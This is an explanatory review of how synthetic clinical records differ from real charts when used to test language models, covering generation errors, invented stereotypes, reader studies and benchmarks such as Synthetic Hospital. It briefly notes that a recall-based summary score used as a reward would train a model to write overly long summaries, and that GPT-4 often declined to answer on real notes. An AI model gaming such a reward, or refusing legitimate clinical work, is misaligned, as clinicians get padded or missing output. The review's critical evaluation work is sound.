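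The professor found most of the patients' stories realistic, with suitable terminology and document structure, but the details had problems. Referral letters explained to psychiatric staff what a common type of antidepressant is for, and some care plans opened as if they were evidence for a court. Doses varied without reason and tended to be too high. The models sometimes suggested valproate for women of childbearing age, although doctors generally avoid prescribing it to them because of the harm it can do. Llama was also vague, describing a depressive episode as treated with lithium and "antipsychotics", a broad class of drugs, and mentioning laboratory tests without naming them or giving the results.

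The team had no real records for comparison, so these differences are departures from what one experienced clinician expects. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes about drugs. But they may keep the explanatory style, which Sharoff and colleagues attribute to training text that is full of textbooks, research papers and court reports and probably contains few real records.

Errors of this sort can raise or lower a test score. A letter that explains the drugs it mentions gives a model help that a hospital chart wouldn't. A note that says only "antipsychotics" may omit the fact that the question depends on, in which case even a model that reads the note perfectly fails.

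Lopes and Félix (2026), in *LusoClin*, did have real notes to compare, though from another country. They trained a small Llama model further on real clinical text and had it write notes in European Portuguese. They then ran software that tags medical terms on the final 54,518 synthetic notes and on 1,000 real Brazilian ones. Dividing their totals by the number of notes gives an interesting pattern:

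| Average per note | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Test results and vital signs | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Drugs | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Doses | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The synthetic notes mention twice as many diagnoses as the real ones but about the same number of measurements, and more drugs but fewer doses. This resembles the vagueness that Sharoff and colleagues noticed in English. In a test of diagnosis, notes like these may state the answer more often than real ones do. However, the tagging software was trained on European Portuguese and may have missed more in the Brazilian notes.

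Lopes and Félix also made their notes tidy on purpose. Their prompt asked for ten sentences in one paragraph and forbade repeated sentences, and a later step deleted any repeats that got through. That makes sense for a readable collection, but it removes the kind of repetition that fills half of Penn Medicine's records. Makers of synthetic data tend to treat repetition, gaps and contradictions as faults, so more careful checking may make their data less like real charts.

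### Rewritten notes

A rewritten note should avoid some of these problems, since its facts come from a real patient. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) tested this on 4.6 million notes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. After removing exact duplicates, they had three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, paraphrase each note in "high-quality" clinical English. The paraphrased notes were shorter than the originals but had longer sentences.

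To see how much information survived, Liu and colleagues trained one prediction program on the original notes and another on the rewritten ones, then tested each on the same kind of notes it was trained on. The rewritten notes did about as well as the originals on three broad tasks: predicting death in hospital, predicting readmission within 30 days, and assigning the stay to a payment category. On a fourth task, assigning diagnosis codes from a list of nearly 8,000, the micro F1 score was 4 to 10% lower with the rewritten notes. Micro F1 combines the share of correct codes that a program finds with the share of its codes that are right, pooled over all codes.

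This is probably because almost any wording can convey that a patient is seriously ill, while a diagnosis code may depend on one phrase. Most of the loss in coding disappeared when the models rewrote notes in pieces of about 150 words instead of whole.

For the five longest notes in a sample of 25, Llama kept only 31% of the original facts when it rewrote each note whole, and 79% when it worked in pieces. But working in pieces also lowered the share of its statements that the original supported, from 90% to 87%. A model that sees only part of a note sometimes fills in what it can't see. Mistral kept 72% of the facts in the same five notes when it rewrote them whole. These figures are rough because another language model checked the facts and the sample was very small.

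One of the team also sorted examples of the errors. Misreading the context was the most common kind:

- An MRI finding that was only likely became a confirmed one.
- A current smoker became a former smoker, and an old pulse reading became the most recent.
- A model misread a line of shorthand and gave a blood pressure value, 142, as the patient's breaths per minute.
- A test of the patient's iron levels turned into treatment with iron supplements.

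In another example, the paraphrase removed a contradiction from the chart. In the original note, a patient said he had no symptoms from low blood sugar, but the note also showed that he did. The rewritten note stated as fact that he had none. A careful doctor would notice the conflict in the original, but the paraphrase kept only the false claim.

Rewriting a note can make a model's test score wrong because the answer key still comes from the original chart. A model loses a point for correctly leaving out a diagnosis code if rewriting deleted the phrase behind it, and gains a point it shouldn't get if rewriting smoothed over a contradiction it would have missed. We can't tell from the experiment by Liu and colleagues which effect is larger, because they trained a new program for each kind of note, whereas a hospital would use one model that had been tested on one kind of text and was then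 given the other.

Rewritten notes may still be useful for training. Adding them to the original training notes raised the program's micro F1 score for rare codes in real notes from 0.04 to 0.10. An occasional false statement does little damage in training because the program also learns from the originals.

### Synthetic tables

Synthetic structured data can have similar flaws, even though they contain no wording that could reveal them as synthetic. The four generators that Kuo and colleagues tested, none of them a language model, matched the overall figures in their heart disease data but did poorly within groups of patients with similar levels of disadvantage. Two of them also produced too narrow a spread of values for measurements such as blood pressure, and so too few unusual patients.

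The synthetic data reproduced the connections between variables less well. Kuo and colleagues ran a program that infers which variables influence which, first on the original data and then on each synthetic version. For every generator, typically more than half of the links the program found in the synthetic data were absent from the original. The effects of individual risk factors were reproduced better, and three of the four generators gave estimates broadly in line with the original's.

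In patient charts, faults like these would produce realistic numbers of patients with atrial fibrillation, on blood thinners and with low blood counts, but too often the wrong combinations of the three. A model that relies on sound medical knowledge to connect them could do worse on such records than on real ones. Comparing totals wouldn't reveal the problem. According to a review that Kuo and colleagues cite, over 80% of studies judge synthetic data mainly by its statistical similarity to real data and its usefulness for prediction.

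### Stereotyped patients

Synthetic patients can differ from real ones in who they are and in what the generator writes about them. Sharoff and colleagues isolated the second difference by giving the models the same combinations of age, diagnosis, treatment and risk for each ethnic group. Llama's stories mentioned marijuana 25 times for White British patients and 1,189 times for Afro-Caribbean patients. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean stories, so the rate per story was about 24 times as high. The rate for cocaine was 3.6 times as high. The difference was much smaller in Mistral's stories, where marijuana was about 1.5 times as frequent for Afro-Caribbean patients.

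Nothing in the stories justified this. It would also interfere with a common use of synthetic patients, checking whether a model treats people differently according to their ethnicity. If a model recommended weaker painkillers for the Afro-Caribbean patients in these records, it might be reacting to the word "Afro-Caribbean" or to the drug use that Llama added. To separate the two, the tester has to change only the patient's ethnicity and keep the rest of the record the same.

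Rewriting real notes leaves less room for inventing stereotypes than writing notes from scratch. Liu and colleagues replaced real notes with rewritten ones and found no significant change in the fairness of their predictions of death and readmission across age, sex and ethnicity. But they measured predictions over large groups and didn't check the text for stereotypes.

Real charts also contain unfair descriptions. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, one patient who had been sober for six years was still listed as a social drinker, and another who had recovered from drug use was still listed as an active user. These errors come from the patient's past, and an earlier or later note may correct them. The marijuana use that Llama invented has no basis in a patient's past, so even a model that searches the whole record can't discover that it is false.

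### What blinded readers can show

Some teams check whether synthetic records are realistic by asking clinicians to rate them. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), three senior liver specialists scored 140 synthetic records of liver cancer patients on a scale from "highly unreasonable" to "fully reasonable", and the average was 4.81 out of 5. That is good evidence against absurd doses and impossible histories. But real charts can contain unreasonable entries, such as warfarin and apixaban listed together, and a synthetic record that reproduced them would score lower on a scale like this.

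A stronger design mixes real and synthetic records and has readers guess which is which. In *Synthetic Hospital*, the researchers first converted the real records so that the structure of the notes wouldn't reveal which ones were real, and physicians then scored close to chance. Lopes and Félix showed medical professionals and students single notes, about nine in ten of them synthetic. Two people judged each of 71 notes, and their agreement was no better than chance (a kappa of −0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

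The two readers agreed on 41 notes, 35 synthetic and six real. They correctly identified 32 of the synthetic notes but also called four of the real notes synthetic. The paper reports this error rate as 67%, though with only six real notes, the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 96%.

Across all votes, including those where the readers disagreed, the readers chose "synthetic" 75% of the time for synthetic notes and 57% for real ones. They may have had some ability to tell the two apart, along with a strong tendency to call everything synthetic.

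Part of the explanation is probably that the real notes were Brazilian, while the readers came from the University of Porto in Portugal. The only reasons listed in the results for calling a real note synthetic are Brazilian vocabulary and medical errors.

The second reason, which is more worrying for testers, is that readers judge a note against their idea of a proper one, and real notes often fall short. A developer who revises synthetic notes until clinicians accept them could remove the errors most needed for testing. After their reader study, Lopes and Félix corrected missing accents, replaced Brazilian expressions and discarded many notes, so readers have not judged the published version of the collection.

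### Realism and difficulty

Even if blinded readers couldn't tell synthetic charts from real ones, that wouldn't show that the synthetic charts are as hard for a model. Readers judge how a page looks, while difficulty depends on the page, the question and the model together. A synthetic chart can therefore look real but differ in difficulty, or look fake and still be as hard as a real one.

Whether a chart looks real to clinicians doesn't determine how hard it is for a model. A cardiologist could write a chart for the man with black stools that any colleague would believe, but a model would need little skill to answer correctly if both medication lists were on one page and the right drug was in the last note. A clumsy machine paraphrase of his real chart might convince nobody and still be hard if it kept all forty notes and every copy of the January list. Readers who see one note at a time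 also can't notice a clue that recurs across a whole test set, such as the right drug always coming last.

Automatic measures of text, such as perplexity, have a related weakness. Perplexity is lower when a language model can predict the next word more easily. Lopes and Félix report that perplexity was 68 for the synthetic notes and 83 for the real ones with one Portuguese model, and 29 and 37 with another. They take the lower figures as a sign of coherent medical writing, but the synthetic notes could also be more formulaic than real ones. Predictable wording is weak evidence that a question is easy, because a model could predict every sentence of a long chart well and still choose the wrong drug.

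Testers can measure some of what makes a record difficult without asking anyone whether it looks real. They can compare a sample of a hospital's charts with a sample of synthetic ones on the number of outdated drugs, the share of duplicated text, and the number of notes between a false entry and its correction.

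## Tests built wholly or partly from synthetic records

Park and colleagues built Synthetic Hospital, released in September 2026, to provide charts as long and disordered as those in clinical work, along with the dependable answer key that real charts lack. Exam questions also have an answer key, but they don't include a chart. Synthetic Hospital contains 1,268 invented patients with 5,602 visits, in a simulated record system that a model can search much as a doctor would. All the raw material comes from public teaching resources, so anyone can download the records without a privacy agreement.

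### From exam questions to patients

The project started with 7,003 practice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exams. For each question, an open language model, Kimi 2.5, listed the diagnosis behind the correct answer, the patient's other conditions, and findings such as symptoms and test results. Software then matched these to standard medical codes.

Next, a program grouped questions that could be about one person. The patients in a group's questions had to be the same sex and close in age, and details about their smoking and drinking could not contradict each other. Each new question also had to share a diagnosis with one already in the group. The program placed 5,602 questions and left out the other 1,401, which had no suitable match or didn't state the patient's age and sex.

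Park and colleagues follow one patient through the process. Three of the questions describe men with type 2 diabetes and sudden kidney injury:

- A 52-year-old is in shock from a perforated appendix.
- A 58-year-old is confused and urinating heavily because of a hyperosmolar hyperglycemic state, a dangerous rise in blood sugar.
- Another 58-year-old has respiratory failure and can't clear carbon dioxide from his blood.

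The program allows an age gap of up to seven years between middle-aged patients, so the three men became one patient. His answer key for diagnosis, made up of the three correct answers, was complete before Kimi wrote him a background with six regular medications and chronic kidney disease and placed the visits at months 0, 8 and 16. Most of the text in his notes comes from the exam questions, divided into the usual sections of a chart. For the later visits, Kimi rewrote the account of the current illness to begin with a sentence or two about his past, and a program added his earlier diagnoses to each note.

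Because the key came before the story, a mistake in the story can't change the three diagnoses, but it can conflict with them. In Kimi's background, the man has already had his appendix removed, although his first visit is for a perforated appendix. Kimi may have entered the operation for that illness as past history. The error probably also affected the answer key for another task, which is to identify what a clinician wants to learn from a scan. A language model wrote the reference answer for that task after reading the patient's background. The answer's list of possible causes at the first visit begins with stump appendicitis, an inflammation of the tissue left after the appendix is removed.

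Real charts contain errors like this too. But nobody planned this one, so the key doesn't say what a model should do about it.

### How far the answer key can be trusted

The main argument for Synthetic Hospital is that its ground truth can be verified. A tester can trace each diagnosis and finding back to a particular exam question, which isn't possible with a real chart. This is an advantage for the diagnosis task, because the answer key is backed by the exam's own answer.

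Other parts of the key depend more on Kimi's judgment. Kimi labeled each finding as key, supporting, background or a distraction, and in a second pass rated how strongly each finding points to each diagnosis. Fixed rules then turned these labels into scores. Two testers will therefore get the same score for the same answer, but that score could be wrong if one of Kimi's labels is wrong.

Park and colleagues checked part of this structure against a physician's list of 119 relationships between diagnoses, such as the one between diabetes and chronic kidney disease. They report that the system contained 111 of them, or 93%. However, physicians had added 15 of the 111 by hand because the automatic methods didn't supply them. Without those, the figure is 96 of 119, or 81%. The team has not yet measured how many false links the system contains.

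The fixed rules can also give odd results. The diagnosis score gives more weight to serious conditions, and sepsis is on the list of the most serious. But the first visit is coded as appendicitis, so perforated appendicitis with septic shock gets only a middle weight, below respiratory failure.

The diagnosis key omits the man's diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease because none of them was the correct answer to a question. A model that lists them neither gains nor loses points. This scoring is fair, but the test can't detect when a model leaves out a patient's chronic illnesses, and recording these is much of the purpose of a problem list.

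Park and colleagues state that their test doesn't explicitly simulate missing data, contradictions or documentation errors, although their introduction names these defects among the features that make real records hard to work with. This deliberate omission is the test's largest. In the gap formula, charts with these defects have a synthetic share close to zero, so the score provides almost no evidence of how a model handles them. The program adds the same regular medications to every note, so a switch from warfarin to apixaban, like that of the man with black stools, could appear only if an exam question described it.

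Because the tester knows the facts behind a synthetic record in advance, they could add defects such as a stopped drug left on the medication list or a deleted test result, and still know the right answer.

### What the models scored

Park and colleagues tested ten models on four tasks, using 200 of the patients. In the diagnosis task, the model lists the patient's conditions with their codes. In the retrieval task, it ranks sections of the chart by relevance to the diagnoses, and the score is the share of its top five that are relevant. In the imaging task, it reads a brief order for a scan, such as one that mentions only pain and fever, and states what the clinician wants to find out. The fourth task is summarization. Seven physicians did the same four tasks for 13 patients.

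| Task | Best model | Physician mean | Range across physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (F1, weighted by severity) | 0.73 (Kimi 2.5) | 0.66 | 0.21–0.89 |
| Retrieval (share of top five relevant) | 0.83 (GPT 5.3) | 0.89 | 0.79–0.96 |
| Imaging question (F1) | 0.52 (GPT 5.3) | 0.28 | 0.21–0.35 |
| Summary (share of key findings included) | 0.55 (Opus 4.6) | 0.05 | 0.01–0.10 |

On diagnosis, the best model scored slightly above the average physician and well below the best physician. The physician average is only a rough figure because there were just 13 patients and the physicians' scores varied widely.

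The paper also reports diagnosis scores above 0.73. In a separate experiment on 100 patients, three models searched the record system themselves instead of receiving the chart as text. GPT 5.3's diagnosis score rose from 0.71 to 0.84. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the three, rose from 0.55 to 0.89, which matched the best physician's score, though on different patients. Summary scores fell, with GPT 5.3 dropping from 0.34 to 0.14.

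Park and colleagues think searching helps with diagnosis because the evidence is spread over many visits. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain very well why the weakest model ranked first. The models may also have found some of the answers already written down. Each later note lists the earlier diagnoses, so a model that finds the last list has two of the man's three answers and only has to work out the third. The researchers describe hiding each note's assessment and plan, but they don't mention hiding these lists.

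All of these scores are already dated, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models. Nobody seems to have published the newer models' results on Synthetic Hospital, but scores on a different test suggest that they would be higher, so it would be a mistake to read 0.73 as the limit of what AI can do with a chart. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues) gives models long tasks in a working record system, and its results page shows GPT-5.5 completing 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, against 32% for Opus 4.6.

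### What the summary score rewards

On summaries, the worst of the ten models scored 0.39, nearly four times as high as the best physician. Either physicians are very poor at summarizing charts or the score measures something other than that skill.

The task is to describe the patient's current problems and how his condition has developed. A doctor might answer that he has diabetes and chronic kidney disease, survived septic shock from a perforated appendix sixteen months ago, had a blood sugar crisis eight months later, and is now in intensive care with respiratory failure. That summary is useful, but it would score close to zero because the answer key for this patient is a list of 20 findings, including fever, rebound tenderness (pain when a doctor releases pressure on the abdomen), excessive thirst and ketones in the urine.

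Each answer key lists at most 20 findings, and the program filled this one before it reached the third visit. A summary could therefore get full marks without mentioning the respiratory failure, and it would get no credit for describing its symptoms unless they had also occurred earlier.

The score doesn't penalize length either. For all ten models it equals exactly one minus the share of findings omitted, so it is recall, although Park and colleagues call it an F1 score, which would normally also account for precision. A model that pasted the entire chart into its answer should score close to 1. The average key has about 19 findings, so the physicians' score of 0.05 means they typically mentioned about one.

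The models' prompts for this task also included coded versions of findings in the chart, which raised GPT 5.3's score from 0.32 to 0.41 in a pilot. The paper doesn't mention giving physicians the coded findings. All three models in the pilot scored above 0.2 without them, so the coded findings explain only part of the difference between the models' and physicians' scores.

Park and colleagues conclude that the best model misses about half of the clinically relevant findings when it summarizes a chart. By the same measure, physicians miss 95%. They are much more likely to have left out the rebound tenderness on purpose, because the appendicitis was over, than to have missed it. So the score probably rewards exhaustive lists more than useful summaries, and it may make a model that writes like a good doctor look worse than it would be in use. The score could also do harm in training, because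 Synthetic Hospital includes 800 patients for that purpose, with automatic scores that developers can use as rewards. A model trained on this score would learn to write very long summaries.

A second version of the task is better designed. The model must write a summary for one specialty, such as cardiology, and loses points for including findings irrelevant to that specialty. Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.68. Physicians didn't attempt this version, so there is no human score for comparison.

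### Rewriting the records with another model

Kimi wrote the records and also ranked first in diagnosis, perhaps because its own writing was easier for it to interpret. To test this, Park and colleagues had GPT 5.3 write new versions of 100 patients' records from the same facts, then ran four models on both versions.

Kimi's diagnosis score was 0.025 higher on GPT 5.3's version than on its own, and GPT 5.3 scored no higher on its own version. Summary and imaging scores also changed by less than 0.05 for every model. This is good evidence that Kimi's first place didn't come from being tested on text it had written.

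On retrieval, however, all four models tested did worse on the new version, by between 0.06 and 0.14. Those are large drops for a task where all ten models score between 0.74 and 0.83. Only one of the four was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result fits badly with the researchers' conclusion that performance depends on the clinical facts and not on which model writes the text.

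The check also compares only two styles, both from language models working with exam questions. A busy surgeon's shorthand probably differs from both styles much more than they differ from each other. The exam questions are also public, so the models may have seen them and their answers in training, and rewriting the questions may not solve this problem. The team keeps the answer keys for 268 patients secret, but that doesn't prevent the models from having seen the original questions and answers.

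### Ten physicians and ten charts

Park and colleagues asked ten licensed physicians to label whole charts as real or synthetic, whereas other reader studies have used single notes. Five charts were synthetic and five came from real patients in MIMIC-IV, matched by sex, age, type of illness and length. Each physician labeled all ten charts, and 53% of the 100 judgments were correct (95% confidence interval 43% to 63%). The physicians also disagreed about which charts looked real, so there was probably no obvious giveaway.

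Before the study, a program converted the real charts to Synthetic Hospital's format. It made several changes:

- It expanded abbreviated laboratory panels into full lists, with one result per line, complete names, units and normal ranges.
- It spelled out codes for how often a patient takes a drug and turned vital signs into sentences.
- It cut radiology reports down to their conclusions.
- It removed the demographics, assessment and plan from the real charts, and the social history from the synthetic ones.
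- It dropped the last admissions from charts that were too long.

The researchers did this so that the layout wouldn't reveal which charts came from MIMIC. They kept the wording of the real notes, including abbreviations such as "CP" for chest pain and "SOB" for shortness of breath. The synthetic example in the paper explains in full sentences how often a man has to change his underwear.

But the physicians compared the synthetic charts with real ones that had lost their layout, many of their abbreviations, and the section where clinicians explain their reasoning during the conversion. A model in a hospital would have to read the originals. The study therefore supports the claim that the medical content is believable, but it can't show that Synthetic Hospital's records resemble a hospital's unconverted charts.

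The sample is also too small to establish the narrower claim. A heading in the paper calls the synthetic records indistinguishable from real ones, but failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The interval is compatible both with guessing and with physicians being right nearly two times in three. If their true rate were 60%, a study with 100 independent judgments would miss the difference from guessing more than half the time. These judgments weren't fully independent, because they all concerned the same ten charts. Only five of those charts were synthetic, so the results are weak evidence about the other 1,263 patients.

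To show that two things are equivalent, researchers first choose the largest difference they would ignore, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Park and colleagues did this when GPT 5.3 rewrote the records, with a limit of 0.05 on each score. With a similar limit here, they would have to show that physicians are right between 45% and 55% of the time. Their data don't show this. A study that could show it would probably need more than 800 independent judgments, spread over many more charts.

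### Cancer letters with known contents

A synthetic test can be much simpler if the task is only to find facts. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, May, Greß and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could take over the slow copying of details from doctors' letters into cancer registries. For each of 240 invented patients with advanced lung cancer, they set 14 facts, such as mutations, treatments and survival time. Two language models then wrote letters containing those facts, and a third, Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried to extract them.

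On sets of 40 letters, Gemini was right 99.5% of the time and took under four minutes, while a human reader was right 98% of the time and took more than two hours. Across all 240 letters, accuracy was above 98% for most facts, and many of the mistakes came from inconsistent date formats.

May and colleagues chose synthetic letters mainly because of privacy. They argue that American and European law rules out sending patient data to cloud models, and that MIMIC's terms of use also restrict it. But they later describe cloud services that comply with the American law as a main route to real use, so the barrier is lower than they first suggest. Their stronger reasons are that they knew the right answers exactly and that other teams can repeat the test. The letters ranged from notes of about 110 words, full of abbreviations, to discharge summaries of over 3,000 words.

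The paper calls its result "an upper-bound estimate of performance in a controlled environment". Gemini may have done well partly because the letters were fairly clean text written by other language models, and each patient had only one letter, so no two documents about a patient could contradict each other.

One of their experiments supports this reading. The team altered 40 of the letters, adding a typing error and an ambiguity or contradiction to each one and removing one fact from it. The typing errors made no difference, but the contradictions and especially the missing facts lowered accuracy substantially. After Gemini flagged the problems and a person clarified them, almost all the answers were right again. That person could presumably supply a missing fact because the researchers knew what they had deleted. In a hospital, somebody would have to ask the patient or find another document,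 and sometimes nobody would know.

The bound is a sensible way to interpret a high score on clean records, and it is more informative than the 99% figure alone. It is not a mathematical bound, and it applies only to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A newer model could do better on real letters than Gemini did on synthetic ones.

### A simulated case that fills in missing findings

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test built from 304 difficult real cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. The doctor or AI system being tested sees only two or three sentences at first, then has to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full article, including the diagnosis, and answers each request.

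The researchers argue for this design because most tests provide all the relevant facts at once, while a doctor has to decide what to look for. In one of their examples, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, in which a model plays a panel of five doctors who debate what to do next, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and he admitted drinking it. An ordinary vignette that mentioned the hand sanitizer would not have shown this difference between the two systems.

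Questions from doctors and models often concerned details that the article didn't mention. At first, the Gatekeeper replied that the information was not available. But a published case mostly contains the details that turned out to matter, so this reply was a clue that the line of questioning was wrong. Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper make up a realistic result that fit the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

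This removes the hint but makes the patient too consistent. Suppose the man with black stools were one of these cases, and the article didn't mention painkillers. The Gatekeeper would invent an answer that fits the published diagnosis. A real patient might be taking ibuprofen for an unrelated reason, or forget to mention it. Real tests also produce false alarms and abnormal results unrelated to the illness, which a good doctor has to recognize. If the invented results always agree with the diagnosis, the system being tested can rely on them more than it should rely on real ones.

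Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possible problems, and found none that gave away the diagnosis. That is reassuring about leaks, but the reviewers were looking for inappropriate hints, not for results that were too tidy.

In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO reached 85.5% at its most accurate setting, while 21 general physicians averaged 20%. The o3 model alone reached 78.6%, so most of the advantage over the physicians came from the underlying model. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the physicians couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. Nori and colleagues had banned online searches because the physicians could have found the published cases.

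A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* in October 2026 and addresses part of this objection. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with them, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. Access to references therefore explains only a small part of the gap. The comparison still leaves out specialists, who would normally see such patients. The new version also adds more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

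These are impressive results for choosing questions and recognizing rare diseases, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the system reads charts. The Gatekeeper finds the relevant fact and states it clearly, so the system never has to decide between two medication lists. The 304 teaching cases also include no healthy patients, as Nori and colleagues point out, so they can't be used to measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

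*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced the first results and described the material as "real-world case records". The patients were real, but a system that asks an unexpected question may get an invented answer. Microsoft now plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes reports that patients there will talk to MAI-DxO themselves and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

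## The same models tested on synthetic and real material

The most direct way to learn what a synthetic score predicts is to test the same models on synthetic and real material. Several teams have done this, but most also changed other things, such as the question or the length of the text. The clearest result comes from pathology.

### Seven models on breast cancer reports

In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data from breast cancer*, Hart and Bergamaschi (2026) built software that uses a language model to copy facts from pathology reports into a database with 229 fields, such as tumor type. They tested seven models, each on 864 synthetic cases and on 6,651 fields that clinical experts had filled in from 90 real reports.

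On the synthetic cases, accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 99.0%. On the real reports, the models found between 61.8% and 87.7% of the values. The paper calls this a "reality gap" of 11 to 32 percentage points, but it compares two different measures. The synthetic accuracy includes 419 cases where the text held no value for the field, and the models nearly always got these right. The experts recorded only values that were present in the real reports, so the real score is recall. The paper also gives recall for the 445 synthetic cases that did have a value to find, which allows a like-for-like comparison:

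| Model | Recall, synthetic | Recall, real | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 87.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 96.4% | 83.7% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 95.1% | 77.6% | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.7% | 77.3% | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93.3% | 70.4% | 22.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.0% | 67.3% | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 |

The gap is a little smaller than the headline figure, but still large. Every model missed values about four to six times as often in the real reports as in the synthetic ones. The models rank in the same order on both sets, which would happen by chance once in 5,040 times if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The correlation between the scores is 0.996. A hospital could have used the synthetic test to choose among these seven models, but it would have greatly underestimated how often the best one misses values in real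 reports.

The relationship is regular enough that a hospital could in principle correct for it. Each point of recall that a model loses on the synthetic cases corresponds to a loss of about 3.5 points on the real ones. By that rule, even a model with a perfect synthetic score would miss about 5% of real values. But the rule comes from one institution's reports and one piece of software, and nobody has checked it on a model outside the original seven.

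The top scores on the synthetic test are also nearing 100%. The two Gemini models differ by about six synthetic cases but by 265 real fields. Newer models will probably score even closer to 100%, where a difference of a few cases could be luck, and the test may then stop ranking them correctly.

Some of the gap probably comes from length. The synthetic items are snippets. For one that reads "Additional Findings: Atypical ductal hyperplasia", the model only has to file that finding under its own name. Real reports average about 74 values, and the model has to match each one to the right field.

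A few synthetic items are strange rather than easy. One contains the words "Tumor Site" and "At least", the number 8, and a programmer's code for missing data. According to the answer key, the 8 means 8 centimeters from the nipple. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "8 o'clock", which is how doctors often describe a position in the breast. In another item, the text says only that the tumor is malignant, but the answer key gives a specific score for how the tumor's glands look. Gemini answered that the score could not be determined and lost the point. A pathologist might well agree with Gemini, so a synthetic test can also make a model look worse than it is.

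The way the real reports were processed and marked could exaggerate the gap. A value counted as found only if it matched the experts' value exactly. Fixed rules also search each report for certain headings and extract the relevant passages before the model reads anything, so if the rules miss a passage, every model loses that field. But these shared losses can't explain most of what the weaker models missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 87.7% of the values, so losses shared by all seven models affect at most 12.3% of the fields, while Llama missed 38.2%.

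Other features of the study could inflate the real results. The experts didn't mark which fields were absent from the real reports, so the scoring didn't penalize a model for inventing values for them. These reports also follow a standard checklist, which makes them tidier than most of a chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.7% on them, but it got 99.5% of the facts right in the synthetic lung cancer letters by May and colleagues. The cancers and the fields differ, but the lower score on tidy real reports suggests that May and colleagues were right to call their result an upper bound.

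### Exam questions and real progress notes

Hart and Bergamaschi's task only requires the model to find what somebody wrote. Alaa and colleagues tested whether models that pass exams can also apply their medical knowledge to real patients, and got a very different result.

For each MedQA question, the researchers converted the correct answer, either a drug or a diagnosis, to a standard code. They then searched a hospital's records for ten progress notes that mentioned the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". If the exam measures usable knowledge, a model that correctly answers a question about apixaban should also do well on ten notes from real patients whose plans involve apixaban.

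They summarized the result with a measure called α:

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on MedQA)

A tester calculates α by keeping only the questions the model answered correctly and finding the share of the matched notes that the model also got right. If the exam predicted real performance perfectly, α would be close to 1, but for GPT-4 it was 0.29.

The paper compares α with each model's overall accuracy on the real notes, finds little difference, and concludes that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict success in practice. But the overall figure already includes the notes that go into α. It is more informative to compare α with accuracy on the notes matched to questions the model got wrong, which we can call β. Every question has ten notes, so β follows from the published figures. If m is the model's accuracy on MedQA, then

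real accuracy = mα + (1 − m)β

| Model | MedQA | Real notes | α | β (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

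Four of the seven models were at least two and a half times as likely to succeed on notes when they had answered the matching exam question correctly, so the exam showed which topics those models knew. For GPT-4 and Chimera Llama, a correct exam answer made little difference to success on the notes.

The models' ranking on the exam did not predict their ranking on the real notes. GPT-4 came second on MedQA and sixth on the notes, while Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA and first on the notes. The paper describes a "modest correlation", but the rank correlation in its table is about −0.04, which is essentially zero. This estimate is very rough because only seven models were tested. With so few, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 before we could confidently tell it from zero, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

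The comparison also has several confounds:

- **Refusals.** GPT-4 often gave no answer when it read the real notes. This probably explains part of its fall, although leaving GPT-4 out only raises the rank correlation to 0.12.
- **Answer choices.** MedQA lists possible answers and the real task didn't. With four options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time. The usual correction for guessing turns Llama 3's 0.54 into (0.54 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.39, which is lower than the 0.48 it scored on real notes. Its apparent drop may come entirely from the format. GPT-4's corrected score of 0.61 is still more than twice its real one.
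- **Loose matching.** A note only had to mention the drug or diagnosis. The cardiologist's note from May, which says that the man with black stools should stop warfarin, could match a question whose answer is warfarin. Alaa and colleagues accept that matching on the answer may be a poor measure of clinical similarity.

All seven models are also far behind current ones, so the experiment is weak evidence about how big the gap is today. But it shows that a hospital can run this kind of check on its own records.

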